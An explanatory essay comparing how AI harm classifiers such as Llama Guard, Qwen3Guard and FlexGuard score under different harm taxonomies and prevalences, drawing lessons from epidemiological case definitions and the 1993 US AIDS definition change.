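# Comparing AI harm classifiers that define harm differently: lessons from epidemiological case definitions

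## Case definitions, harm taxonomies and the measures used to score a classifier

A harm classifier is a program that labels content as harmful or harmless. Companies run classifiers on what people type into AI chatbots and what the chatbots write back, and researchers use them to measure how often a model produces harmful content. Developers publish a test score with nearly every new classifier. They often define harm differently from one another, as do the people who build the tests, so the scores may not be comparable even though most are the same statistic, on a scale from 0 to 1.

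Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads through populations, have long faced this problem. They have to define a case of measles before they can count cases, and two health departments that use different definitions will report different numbers from the same epidemic. Epidemiologists have developed ways to compare counts made under different definitions, and some of these may also work for harm classifiers.

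### How epidemiologists decide what to count

Epidemiologists use a case definition, a written set of criteria, to decide whether a person or event counts as a case of a disease. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes many of them and works through several in *Lesson 1*, an introductory epidemiology text. To count as a case of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, a patient must have a compatible illness, such as meningitis, and a laboratory must have grown the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* from a part of the body that is normally sterile, such as the blood. Investigators of a 2000 outbreak in North Carolina kept these clinical and laboratory criteria and added limits of place and time, counting only residents of Winston-Salem who fell ill between October 24, 2000 and January 4, 2001. CDC's *Outbreak and Case Definitions* adds limits of person, such as age or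 occupation. Some diseases have no distinctive laboratory finding. The definition of Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness of unknown cause, requires at least five days of fever, at least four of five physical findings (a rash is one) and no better explanation.

Many case definitions are graded by the strength of the evidence. Under the 1996 US definition of measles, anyone with a fever and a rash was a suspected case. A probable case needed a rash lasting at least three days, a temperature of at least 38.3°C, and a cough, runny nose or red eyes, with no informative laboratory result and no known link to a confirmed case. A confirmed case needed either laboratory proof, or the same symptoms and a link to another confirmed case. A patient can therefore move from suspected to confirmed, or be removed from the count, when the laboratory results come back.

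How strict a case definition should be depends on what the count is for. CDC's definition of a suspected rubella case is "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", which also covers measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Officials accept those false positives when they want to catch every case. An investigator looking for the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak will prefer to count only patients with a confirmed infection, because including people with diarrhea from other causes would make the source harder to find.

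Surveillance case definitions serve a different purpose from diagnosis. A doctor treating one patient can use whatever evidence is at hand, but a surveillance officer needs every county to apply the same rule, so that a difference between two counties' counts reflects a difference in disease. CDC's 1997 *Case Definitions for Infectious Conditions Under Public Health Surveillance* states that a physician may diagnose a disease in a patient who doesn't meet the surveillance definition. For example, doctors diagnose and treat diphtheria of the skin, but the national count leaves it out because the definition covers only the respiratory form.

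Uniform case definitions are fairly recent. Before 1990, US states often applied different criteria to similar cases. The CDC now revises its definitions every year. Definitions still differ between countries. *The Open Syndrome Definition as a Machine-Readable Standard for Public Health* (2026) proposes a format for case definitions that computers can read, and presents a European definition of measles alongside a different one from India.

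### What a harm classifier labels, and who supplies the answers

A harm definition is the counterpart of a case definition: the full rule for deciding whether a piece of content is harmful. Its most visible part is a harm taxonomy, a list of categories with rules for what falls in each. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential guard model, a model that labels the prompts or responses of an AI system as safe or unsafe. Its taxonomy had six harm categories, including sexual content and criminal planning, with guidelines for separating harmful from acceptable content in each.

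A guard model may judge the user's prompt, the system's response or a whole conversation. Some, such as Qwen3Guard, can also judge a response as the chatbot writes it (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, *SalamahBench*, 2026). Many guard models learn one harm definition in training, whereas a policy-following classifier applies a written definition that it reads at run time. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests policy-following classifiers by giving them a conversation and a policy and requiring them to list every rule that the conversation breaks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs each image with two policies that require opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it is right under both.

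Scoring a classifier requires reference labels, the answers treated as correct. People usually supply these, now sometimes with help from language models. Inan and colleagues had Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe the company's models for weaknesses) label 13,997 prompts and responses. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, had three annotators judge each item of their test set and took the majority answer. The annotators' agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) first had three language models label each item using the same 15-part taxonomy. It accepted the 20,133 labels on which all three agreed and left the other 12,327 items (38%), where the models disagreed about safety or category, to human experts.

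Labels like these are much less reliable than a bacterial culture. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that new annotators who judged prompts from the WildGuard collection agreed with the original label on 72.5% of them. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A classifier that matched the new annotators perfectly would therefore be scored as wrong on 27.5% of the prompts under the original labels.

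### Three layers under one score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme from the social sciences that separates a loosely held concept from its explicit definition, and the definition from the instruments that apply it. Their example is text that demeans social groups. The concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". A definition might name certain groups and list patterns, such as likening a group to an animal. Annotators or a classifier then count those patterns.

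A single score for a harm classifier combines three things: the concept of harm, the written definition, and how well the classifier applies that definition. Two people can disagree about whether a sexist joke harms anyone. If they agree that it does, they can still write a rule that leaves out half of such jokes. Even when the rule is clear, the classifier can apply it incorrectly.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, find much the same split among human annotators, who may hold different values, read an ambiguous policy differently, or make mistakes. A ban on "offensive language", for instance, leaves open whether a teacher may quote it. They acknowledge that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing whose values to follow. They also note that two popular datasets,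 BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, come with safe and unsafe labels but no detailed guidelines. Without that middle layer, nobody can tell whether a classifier that contradicts a label has misapplied the rule or applied a different one.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from the company Astroware AI, shows how much a classifier's score can depend on the definition of harm behind the benchmark labels. The developers checked 1,420 items on which their model and the benchmark labels disagreed against their own written policy. Under that policy, the benchmark was wrong on 51.5% of the items and the model on 45.6%, and the rest were too ambiguous to call. For example, the benchmark labelled the prompt "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful, but the policy classed it as safe. Correcting the labels raised the smaller model's F1, the usual summary score for guard models, from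 0.909 to 0.953.

The developers call such labels mistakes, which seems too strong. Someone who counts jokes about a sex as harmful labelled that prompt correctly, and much of what the exercise measured may be the difference between two definitions. The developers also rechecked only the labels that the model disagreed with. If the model and the benchmark agreed but were both wrong under the policy, the label stayed the same, so the correction could only raise the score.

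### Scope, threshold and unit

Written harm definitions differ in scope, threshold and the unit judged. Scope is the range of content a definition covers. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the category definitions of 17 safety taxonomies. NVIDIA's Aegis taxonomy has a category for profanity, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 does not, so an otherwise innocent message full of swearing is unsafe under Aegis and safe under Llama Guard 3.

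A category's threshold is how bad content has to be to fall within it. Llama Guard 3 has a category for specialized advice, which covers any response containing specialized financial, medical or legal advice. Abdelnasser and colleagues, working from the taxonomy of the industry consortium MLCommons, use a category of the same name, but theirs covers only advice that is harmful or unqualified and lacks proper disclaimers. A sound answer about a drug dose, with a note to check with a doctor, falls within Llama Guard 3's category but not theirs. Inan and colleagues had warned that two taxonomies can have the same categories but different thresholds. *CourtGuard* (2026), which judges content against written policies, likewise attributes its remaining disagreements with one jailbreak benchmark to policy scope, borderline content and how much indirect guidance counts as help.

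The unit is the item that gets the label. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The prompt is safe and the response is unsafe, so a single label for the pair can record only one of those judgements. Taxonomies also differ in what their categories describe about the unit. Of the 174 categories that Egal and Taskin examined, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe the user's intent and 15 describe the user's situation. The other 30 had no definition or one too vague to code.

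### Sensitivity, specificity, precision, prevalence and F1

Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that a classifier flags; machine-learning papers call it recall. Specificity is the share of truly harmless items that it leaves unflagged. Precision starts from the flags and gives the share of them that are truly harmful. (Medicine calls this positive predictive value.) Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful under a stated definition. "Truly", in every one of these, means "according to the reference labels". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

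$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A harmonic mean sits close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a very low precision sinks F1 however good the sensitivity is. And precision depends on prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the standard formula, with *Se* for sensitivity, *Sp* for specificity and π for prevalence:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \, Se}{\pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}$$

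The last term is the false alarms, which come from harmless items. They make up a larger share of all flags as harm becomes rarer. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 might be run first on a test set that is half harmful and then on live traffic where 1 item in 1,000 is harmful.

| | Test set | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful items | 5,000 | 1,000 |
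| Harmful items flagged | 4,500 | 900 |
| Harmless items flagged | 250 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.018 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.035 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. On the live traffic a moderator would open about 55 false alarms for every real one.

The same effect appears in measured data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector whose precision averaged 0.955 on two pools of data in which most items were positive. On a pool with 10.5% positives, its precision was 0.183, close to the 0.177 that the formula had predicted. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026, in *SITO*) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial content safety service. On English test sets that were about half harmful, F1 ranged from 0.918 to 0.961 across six kinds of harm. At a prevalence of 1%, Tuzhykov's cautious lower bounds on precision were only 8% to 20%. The true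 figures may be much better, since the service raised no false alarms in three of the six categories. But each category had little more than a hundred harmless items, so a true false alarm rate of 3% could have gone unseen, and at 1% prevalence that rate would make most of the service's flags false.

Prevalence also determines the F1 of a useless classifier that flags everything. Its sensitivity is 1 and its precision equals the prevalence, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π). *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates this baseline for R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge records of AI agents at work. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, scored 0.702.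 Readers can therefore learn very little from an F1 of 0.70 without knowing the prevalence.

The same caution applies to scores for single categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) compares five classifiers of very different sizes, and all five do badly on the same three of seven categories, with F1 between 0.29 and 0.42. The paper attributes this to the category definitions rather than the models. That is plausible, but if those categories are also rare in the test set, their rarity alone would lower every model's F1.

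A broader definition of harm raises prevalence because more of the same items count as harmful. Tuzhykov's test set can be used to check how this affects a classifier's score. Under its definition, a message is harmful if a moderator ought to see it, so the 1,179 harmful cases include 365 in which a victim or bystander reports ongoing harm. Other definitions would leave such messages out; Egal and Taskin found no category for a user's report of harm by another person in any of the 17 taxonomies. Under Tuzhykov's definition, and across all languages, the service flagged 1,074 of the harmful cases and raised 18 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.946. If the 365 reports are relabelled as harmless and the service's decisions stay the same, it has caught 774 of 814 harmful cases, the 300 reports it flagged become additional false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.812.

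The same classifier scored 0.946 and 0.812 on the same set of messages under different definitions of harm. If these scores had been reported for two products, readers would have assumed that one was the better classifier. So when two classifiers' scores differ, how much of the gap comes from how well they classify, and how much from the definitions used to score them?

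## One guard model scored on benchmarks with different harm definitions

Scoring one classifier under several harm definitions is a direct way to find out how much the definition matters. Developers nearly do this already, because they usually test a guard model on several public benchmarks, each with its own definition. The table below compares four current taxonomies, using the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) by Alibaba's Qwen team; Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* for Llama Guard 4; *AEGIS2.0* (2025) by Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, which describes an NVIDIA dataset; and OpenAI's guide to its moderation models.

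| | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4 | Aegis 2.0 | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 9 | 14 | 21 | 13 |
| Profanity | Only "offensive language", under unethical acts | No category | Own category | No category |
| Specialized advice | No category | Any specialized financial, medical or legal advice | Unauthorized advice | No category |
| Political content | Demonstrably false claims about governments, history or public figures | False information about how elections work | Politics, misinformation and conspiracy theories | No category |
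| Copyright | Own category | Own category | Own category, with trademarks and plagiarism | No category |
| Private information | Own category | Own category | Own category | No category |
| Jailbreak attempts | Own category, for prompts only | No category | No category | No category |

Content that has no category of its own can still be harmful under another category. OpenAI has no category for profanity, for example, but swearing at someone could still count as harassment.

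OpenAI's violence category is broad, even though its overall definition looks the narrowest in the table. The category covers any content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. In the guide's worked example, the model scores a frame from a war film above 0.8 for violence. The violent crimes category in Meta's Llama Guard 4 covers only content that enables, encourages or excuses such crimes. A battle scene in a novel would therefore fall under OpenAI's category but not Meta's, while sound legal advice would count as harmful only under Meta's definition. Neither definition is simply stricter, so making a classifier stricter or more lenient across the board can't turn one into the other.

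The developers also differ in the unit they label and in how they treat refusals. OpenAI warns that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, whereas Ghosh and colleagues count refusals as safe. Their annotators judged whole conversations, with about 74% agreement, and Aegis 2.0 gives each prompt its conversation's label. A harmless question that received a harmful answer can therefore be labeled a harmful prompt.

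### Strict and loose modes in Qwen3Guard

The Qwen team tried to deal with conflicting definitions of harm by giving its guard model, Qwen3Guard, a third label. The model classes content as safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means that whether the content is harmful depends on the context or the application. Users can choose strict mode, which counts controversial content as unsafe, or loose mode, which counts it as safe.

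Few of the team's training examples had the new label at first, so the team generated it. They split the training data into two halves. On the first half they trained two models with different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Both models then labelled the second half, and wherever they disagreed, the item became controversial. The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, and finally used a larger model to clean up the labels. (The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* is inconsistent about the mixes. It notes that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then lists the strict model as the one with extra safe examples.)

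"Controversial" therefore marks items close to the classifier's dividing line. Nobody compared two written policies to find the items on which they differ, but the test scores suggest that the label covers many of those items anyway.

The Qwen team multiplies F1 by 100, and the rest of this section does the same. On OpenAI Moderation, a benchmark with labels based on OpenAI's categories, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. On Aegis, the forerunner of Aegis 2.0, it scored 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. The model gives the same answers in both modes, and only the treatment of the middle label changes. Yet against the seven other guard models in the comparison, switching from strict to loose moves Qwen3Guard from last place to third on OpenAI Moderation and from first to fourth on Aegis.

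Other guard models also rank differently depending on the benchmark. Llama Guard 3 scores 7.4 points higher than WildGuard on OpenAI Moderation but 17.9 points lower on Aegis.

The choice of mode also affects the headline average. These are the F1 scores of the largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, and a rival model on seven English benchmarks of user prompts:

| Benchmark | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-8B, loose |
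|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.5 | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 74.1 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 90.3 | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 98.7 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.1 | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average | 87.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |

PolyGuard-Qwen-7B has a higher average than Qwen3Guard in either mode. But the Qwen team reports an average of 90.0 for Qwen3Guard, the highest in the comparison, by using the score from the better mode on each benchmark. A note under the team's table discloses this.

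Having two modes is reasonable because companies have different policies, and a classifier that can follow only one will score poorly on benchmarks that follow another. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmarks label borderline prompts safe on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others label any risky prompt unsafe. This would explain why the modes matter less for responses. On seven response benchmarks, the 8B model's scores in the two modes differ by 6.3 points on one and by less than 2 on each of the others.

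The average of 90.0 is still hard to compare with PolyGuard's 87.0, because the Qwen team picked the mode that scored best on each test, while the other models had only one setting. A user with new data would have to pick the mode in advance, perhaps by reading the policy. The comparison would have been fair if the team had done the same, or had also tuned the other models for each benchmark.

Neither mode helps when a definition leaves out a whole subject. The Qwen team built a Chinese test of politically sensitive content, on which its 8B model scored 88.6 for prompts in strict mode. PolyGuard-Qwen-7B scored 48.3, and the other models scored between 5.7 and 19.8. PolyGuard's developers probably had not trained it to count the same political content as harmful. Language can't be the main reason for its low score, since it reached 87.2 on a Chinese translation of WildGuardTest.

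### The same prompts under three levels of strictness

Besides their definitions of harm, the seven benchmarks differ in how hard their prompts are and what share of them are harmful. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a collection of 40 safety datasets, lists 7% of ToxicChat and 31% of OpenAI Moderation as harmful. False alarms lower F1 more when harm is rare, so a loose setting would have an advantage on ToxicChat even if all the benchmarks defined harm the same way. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests contain only harmful prompts, so a stricter setting can never score lower on them.

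*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the items fixed and changed only the labels. Its benchmark, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs, all from existing datasets. For each item, a language model proposed a category and one of five severity tiers, from benign to extreme. Human annotators then checked and corrected these in two rounds, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The model's labels matched the humans' on 69.9% of the prompts and 63.2% of the responses.

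The tiers give three harm definitions. Under the strict definition, only benign items are safe. Under the moderate one, low-tier items are also safe, and under the loose one, everything below the high tier is safe. Epidemiologists use the same basic design when they classify one set of records under both an old and a new case definition.

Changing the labels alone reversed the ranking. Ding and colleagues first ran several guard models with their ordinary settings. Under the strict prompt labels, Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 82.6, ahead of BingoGuard, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. Under the loose labels, it scored 54.8 on the same prompts and came last. In loose mode, its score rose from 58.0 under the strict labels to 66.7 under the loose ones.

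They then gave each model a better chance by tuning it separately for each definition. A guard model of this kind assigns a number *z* to each possible answer, and they turned the numbers for "unsafe" and "safe" into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

The tuned classifier flags an item if this probability reaches a threshold chosen for each definition on a separate set of labelled items. GPT-5 and other general models instead received different instructions for each definition.

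Scores still differed widely between definitions. Ding and colleagues report a 19.2% relative drop in Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts between the strict and loose labels, from 83.0 to 67.1, or about 16 points. WildGuard lost 19.6 points, and GPT-5 lost 6.6 between its best definition and its worst.

Much of the loss may come from changes in prevalence, although Ding and colleagues take these drops as evidence that guard models are brittle. FlexBench is designed so that 50% of its items are harmful under the strict definition, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.83 under every definition would score 83.0 on the strict labels and 70.9 on the loose ones. On those assumptions, prevalence alone would account for 12 of the 16 points that Qwen3Guard lost. The exact share depends on the model's real sensitivity and specificity.

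However, prevalence can't explain the results for responses, where Qwen3Guard's tuned F1 rose from 69.2 under the strict labels to 79.5 under the loose ones, even though harmful items were half as common. The model seems to be poor at telling mildly harmful responses from benign ones, which matters only under the strict definition.

Some of the tuning also went wrong. After tuning, WildGuard scored 66.67 on responses under the strict labels and 54.55 under the moderate ones, exactly what it would have scored by flagging everything. Tuning lowered its score under the moderate labels by 23 points, from 77.54 with its ordinary settings. FlexBench shows that this way of tuning does not remove the differences between definitions, but better tuning might do more. For Qwen3Guard, tuning worked about as well as choosing the right mode under the strict and loose labels, and gained about 4 points under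 the moderate ones.

### A severity score instead of a yes or no

Ding and colleagues' remedy is FlexGuard, a guard model that gives each item a harm category and a severity score from 0 to 100. Users set the score threshold to suit their policy. The suggested thresholds are 20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, but users with a small labelled sample can instead choose the threshold that works best on that sample.

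Most public datasets have only safe and unsafe labels, so the researchers had a language model score the training items against a written rubric, with about 20 points for each severity tier. To make the scores agree with the original labels, they compressed the scores of items labelled safe into the range from 0 to 40, and those of items labelled unsafe into the range from 40 to 100. A raw score of 50 became 20 for a safe item and 70 for an unsafe one. They first trained FlexGuard to imitate these judgements, then used reinforcement learning. The reward ranged from +2 for an exact score to −2 for the largest possible error, with 1 point added for the correct category or subtracted for a wrong one.

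With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard scored 84.0, 83.1 and 78.3 on prompts under the strict, moderate and loose labels. Its score fell by less than 6 points while the share of harmful items halved, a much better result than Qwen3Guard's.

FlexGuard had an advantage, though, because unlike its rivals, it was trained on scores based on the same rubric as FlexBench's labels. On five public prompt benchmarks with their original labels, its average of 84.0 only matched that of Qwen3Guard in loose mode and was slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4.

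A severity score also lets users adjust only the threshold of a harm definition, not the subjects it covers. None of FlexGuard's seven harm categories is for copyright or specialized advice, so no threshold will make it enforce a policy on those subjects. Its scale also depends on earlier definitions, because the adjustment of training scores kept every item on the side of 40 that matched its label in the source dataset.

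### Collapsing every category to safe or unsafe

Most comparisons of guard models deal with conflicting taxonomies by dropping the categories and keeping two labels, safe and unsafe. Bassani and Sanchez did this for all 40 datasets in GuardBench, on which they tested 13 models, because they couldn't map every dataset's categories to a common list. Some datasets had no categories, only prompts chosen for being harmful. *AprielGuard* (2025), a report on a guard model from ServiceNow, similarly argues that comparisons by category are unreliable because datasets and models define their categories in incompatible ways.

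Every model can assign one of two labels, so all the models can be scored on the same items against the same labels within any one dataset. The scores then show which model comes closest to that dataset's definition of harm, which is useful to anyone who shares that definition.

Bassani and Sanchez go further and argue that their datasets share one distinction between safe and unsafe despite differences in labelling, but their own results make this doubtful. They tested two versions of Llama Guard that other researchers had trained further, one on a strict policy and one on a permissive policy. The permissive version scored higher on OpenAI Moderation (75.6 to 65.8), while the strict version scored higher on ProsocialDialog, a set of conversations (79.2 to 69.1). Prevalence may again be part of the reason, because 60% of ProsocialDialog is unsafe, about twice the share in OpenAI Moderation.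 But we would expect a reversal of this size if the two datasets had different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

In another experiment, they gave the general-purpose model Mistral two written policies in turn, with largely the same content in different words. Switching from the first policy to the second raised Mistral's F1 from 41.5 to 67.1 on ToxicChat and lowered it from 64.8 to 42.7 on the conversations in HarmfulQA. A single "safe or unsafe" score for Mistral would depend heavily on which policy the testers used.

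*AprielGuard* pools 11 of the datasets and reports nearly equal F1 scores for Qwen3Guard-8B, 88 in strict mode and 89 in loose mode. These pooled scores hide a larger difference in the errors each mode makes. Strict mode has a sensitivity of 94% and wrongly flags 18% of safe items, while loose mode has a sensitivity of 87% and wrongly flags 9%. Two closely related datasets, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, supply 67% of the pooled items, so the pooled score mostly reflects how their creators define harm. *AprielGuard* does, however, list both modes separately for every benchmark.

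Reducing a model's output to safe or unsafe is more awkward when the model has three labels. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, pooled 79,331 items and ranked 14 guard models by sensitivity. Qwen3Guard-4B comes first, with a sensitivity of 84.0%, if its "controversial" label counts as unsafe, and tenth, with 46.8%, if it counts as safe. They counted it as unsafe because they consider missed harm worse than false alarms. That's a reasonable policy for some products, but sensitivity doesn't account for false alarms, so a program that flagged everything would have ranked first.

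The pool's definition of harm also affects which models look weak. The pool counts profanity as harm, but Llama Guard 4 has no category for it and caught only 12.1% of the profane items, compared with 80.7% of the violent ones. Harsh and colleagues describe the model as conservative and suspect that it relies on keywords, but its low score on profanity may simply reflect Meta's definition. That definition doesn't explain all the misses, since the model also caught less than a third of the hate speech and the sexual content, both of which Meta's taxonomy covers.

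The labels are a further problem because about 85% of the items come from RealToxicityPrompts, where the label depends on a toxicity score from another classifier, Google's Perspective API. Bassani and Sanchez had excluded that dataset for this reason. Harsh and colleagues label an item unsafe if its score is above 0.5, and they also tried other cutoffs. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.7 reduces the unsafe share of the whole pool from 90.6% to 24.5%, and Qwen3Guard's F1 from 81.9 to 49.4. At a cutoff of 0.3, flagging every item would give an F1 of 95.1, far higher than any of the five leading models.

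An equal-weight average keeps the largest dataset from dominating, but it still mixes definitions of harm. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, averages F1 this way over WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Some of the models it compares follow their developers' policies, while others need a policy from the user, so Artificial Analysis wrote one for them. The version for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard allows a steamy romance scene between consenting adults, which Qwen3Guard's sexual content category appears to forbid. The reference labels follow neither policy. Artificial Analysis concludes that future tests should check whether a model can follow a policy supplied at run time.

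A few researchers have kept the definitions separate instead. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark unrelated to the PolyGuard model, draws more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents and reports results for each domain. Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on items based on the EU AI Act, a difference that an average would hide. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) similarly tests an image guard model under five policies.

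Another option is to relabel the benchmarks under one policy. *CourtGuard* audited samples from several benchmarks and changed the labels that contradicted its own policy, based on the rules of MLCommons and OpenAI. The paper stresses that a changed label doesn't mean the original was wrong, since the benchmark's creators may have had a different policy in mind. The audit covered only a subset of the items, so the corrected benchmarks can still contain labels from more than one definition.

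## AIDS in 1993 and COVID-19 in 2020: counts that jumped when the definition changed

Ding and colleagues relabelled FlexBench without changing its items, so any change in a score came from the labels. Health departments can rarely isolate the effect of a new definition this way. They tend to revise a case definition in the middle of an epidemic, so the next count reflects both the new rules and any change in the epidemic itself. This happened with AIDS in the United States in 1993 and with COVID-19 in China in 2020, and epidemiologists adjusted the two series of counts in different ways.

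### What the United States added in January 1993

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that attacks CD4 cells, the white blood cells that coordinate much of the immune response. Under the 1987 definition, a person with HIV became an AIDS case only after developing one of 23 conditions, such as *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. But by the early 1990s doctors were using drugs to delay these illnesses. In *1993 Revised Classification System for HIV Infection and Expanded Surveillance Case Definition*, Castro, Ward and colleagues report that among gay and bisexual men with AIDS, the share with *Pneumocystis* pneumonia fell from 62% in 1988 to 46% in 1990. As treatment improved, people whose immune systems had already failed took longer to meet the old definition.

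From January 1, 1993, the CDC kept the 23 conditions and added four more ways for a person with laboratory-confirmed HIV to count as a case:

- a CD4 count under 200 cells per microliter of blood, or CD4 cells making up less than 14% of all lymphocytes (the wider class of white blood cells they belong to)
- pulmonary tuberculosis
- recurrent pneumonia, meaning at least two episodes within a year
- invasive cervical cancer

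The CD4 criterion mattered most, because it needs only a blood test and a person can meet it while feeling well.

CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* reports that cases among adults and adolescents rose 111%, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993. In Los Angeles County, the monthly count rose even more sharply, from 344 in December to 1,609 in January, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

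The CDC could break the 1993 total down by the criterion each person had met:

| Criterion | Cases reported in 1993 |
|---|---|
| One of the 23 conditions in the old definition | 48,068 |
| Low CD4 count only | 50,061 |
| Pulmonary tuberculosis | 3,988 |
| Recurrent pneumonia | 1,251 |
| Invasive cervical cancer | 151 |

(The rows add up to 19 more than the total because a few people had more than one of the last three illnesses.) Cases that met the old definition had fallen by 2%.

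### The backlog and the change in who was counted

Part of the jump came from a one-time backlog of people who had already had a low CD4 count for months or years and all became reportable on the same day. Of the cases reported in 1993, doctors had diagnosed 56% in an earlier year, compared with 42% of those reported in 1992. Leaving out these earlier diagnoses in both years reduces the rise from 111% to about 60%. As the backlog cleared, quarterly reports fell from 33,875 cases in the first quarter of 1993 to 18,957 in the last.

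The backlog also distorted the following year's comparison. Health departments reported 63,101 cases in the first nine months of 1994, against 88,075 in the same months of 1993. Anyone whose data began in 1993 would have seen a 28% fall and might have concluded that the epidemic was shrinking.

Castro and colleagues had expected 50,000 to 60,000 cases in 1993 under the old criteria. They thought the new definition could add about 75% and warned that the effect would be largest at the start. CDC later compared the projected 75% with the actual 111% and credited health departments with adopting the new criteria quickly. The two percentages seem to have different baselines, though. The 75% is an addition to the 1993 count expected under the old criteria, while the 111% is the rise since 1992. Adding 75% to the expected 50,000 to 60,000 cases gives 87,500 to 105,000, and the actual total falls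 inside that range.

The new criteria also changed the mix of cases. People who qualified only under these criteria had a median CD4 count of 121, compared with 44 for the rest, and 88% were alive when reported, compared with 66%. A death rate calculated from all AIDS cases would therefore have fallen in 1993 even if no patient had lived longer. Reported cases rose by 189% among people with hemophilia, perhaps because doctors tested this group so often. The new criteria accounted for 35% of the cases in North Carolina and 71% in Colorado, so comparisons between states also changed.

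Some of the changes were real, however. Reported cases rose by 151% among women and 105% among men, and the new criteria, which included cervical cancer, explain only part of that difference. On the old criteria, cases rose by 10% among women and fell by 4% among men. Women's share of all cases went from 13.4% in 1992 to 15.1% in 1993 on the old criteria and 16.0% on the new ones, so about two-thirds of the increase in their share would have appeared without any change of definition.

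### Continuing the old AIDS series

This kind of breakdown was possible because the new definition included all of the old one and because health departments recorded which criterion each person met. They also all used the same case report form, according to *Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, a federal page of statistical definitions.

Even so, CDC warned that the old definition would not have produced exactly 48,068 cases. The figure could be too low, because a clinic that had reported a patient for a low CD4 count might never report an AIDS illness that the patient also had or developed later. *Improving the Representativeness of Behavioral and Clinical Surveillance for Persons with HIV* explains that records of these illnesses had been quite complete before 1993 because nobody could count as a case without one. The figure could also be too high, because staff who followed up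 a low CD4 count might find an illness they would otherwise have missed.

CDC therefore estimated when people counted by CD4 alone would have developed an AIDS illness, in *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*, published in November 1994. It used data from a separate project on people with HIV to find the time from a given CD4 count to the first such illness, which had a median of 19 months. The agency used the full spread of times to give the CD4-only cases estimated dates of illness, added these to the illnesses that doctors had reported, and adjusted both for reporting delays.

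The resulting estimates were 60,000 new AIDS illnesses in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3%. These figures are higher than the old-definition counts partly because they count illnesses by the year they occurred and are adjusted for late reports. The estimate rose by 23% among people infected through heterosexual contact, while reported cases rose by 130%. It fell by 1% among gay and bisexual men, while reported cases rose by 87%.

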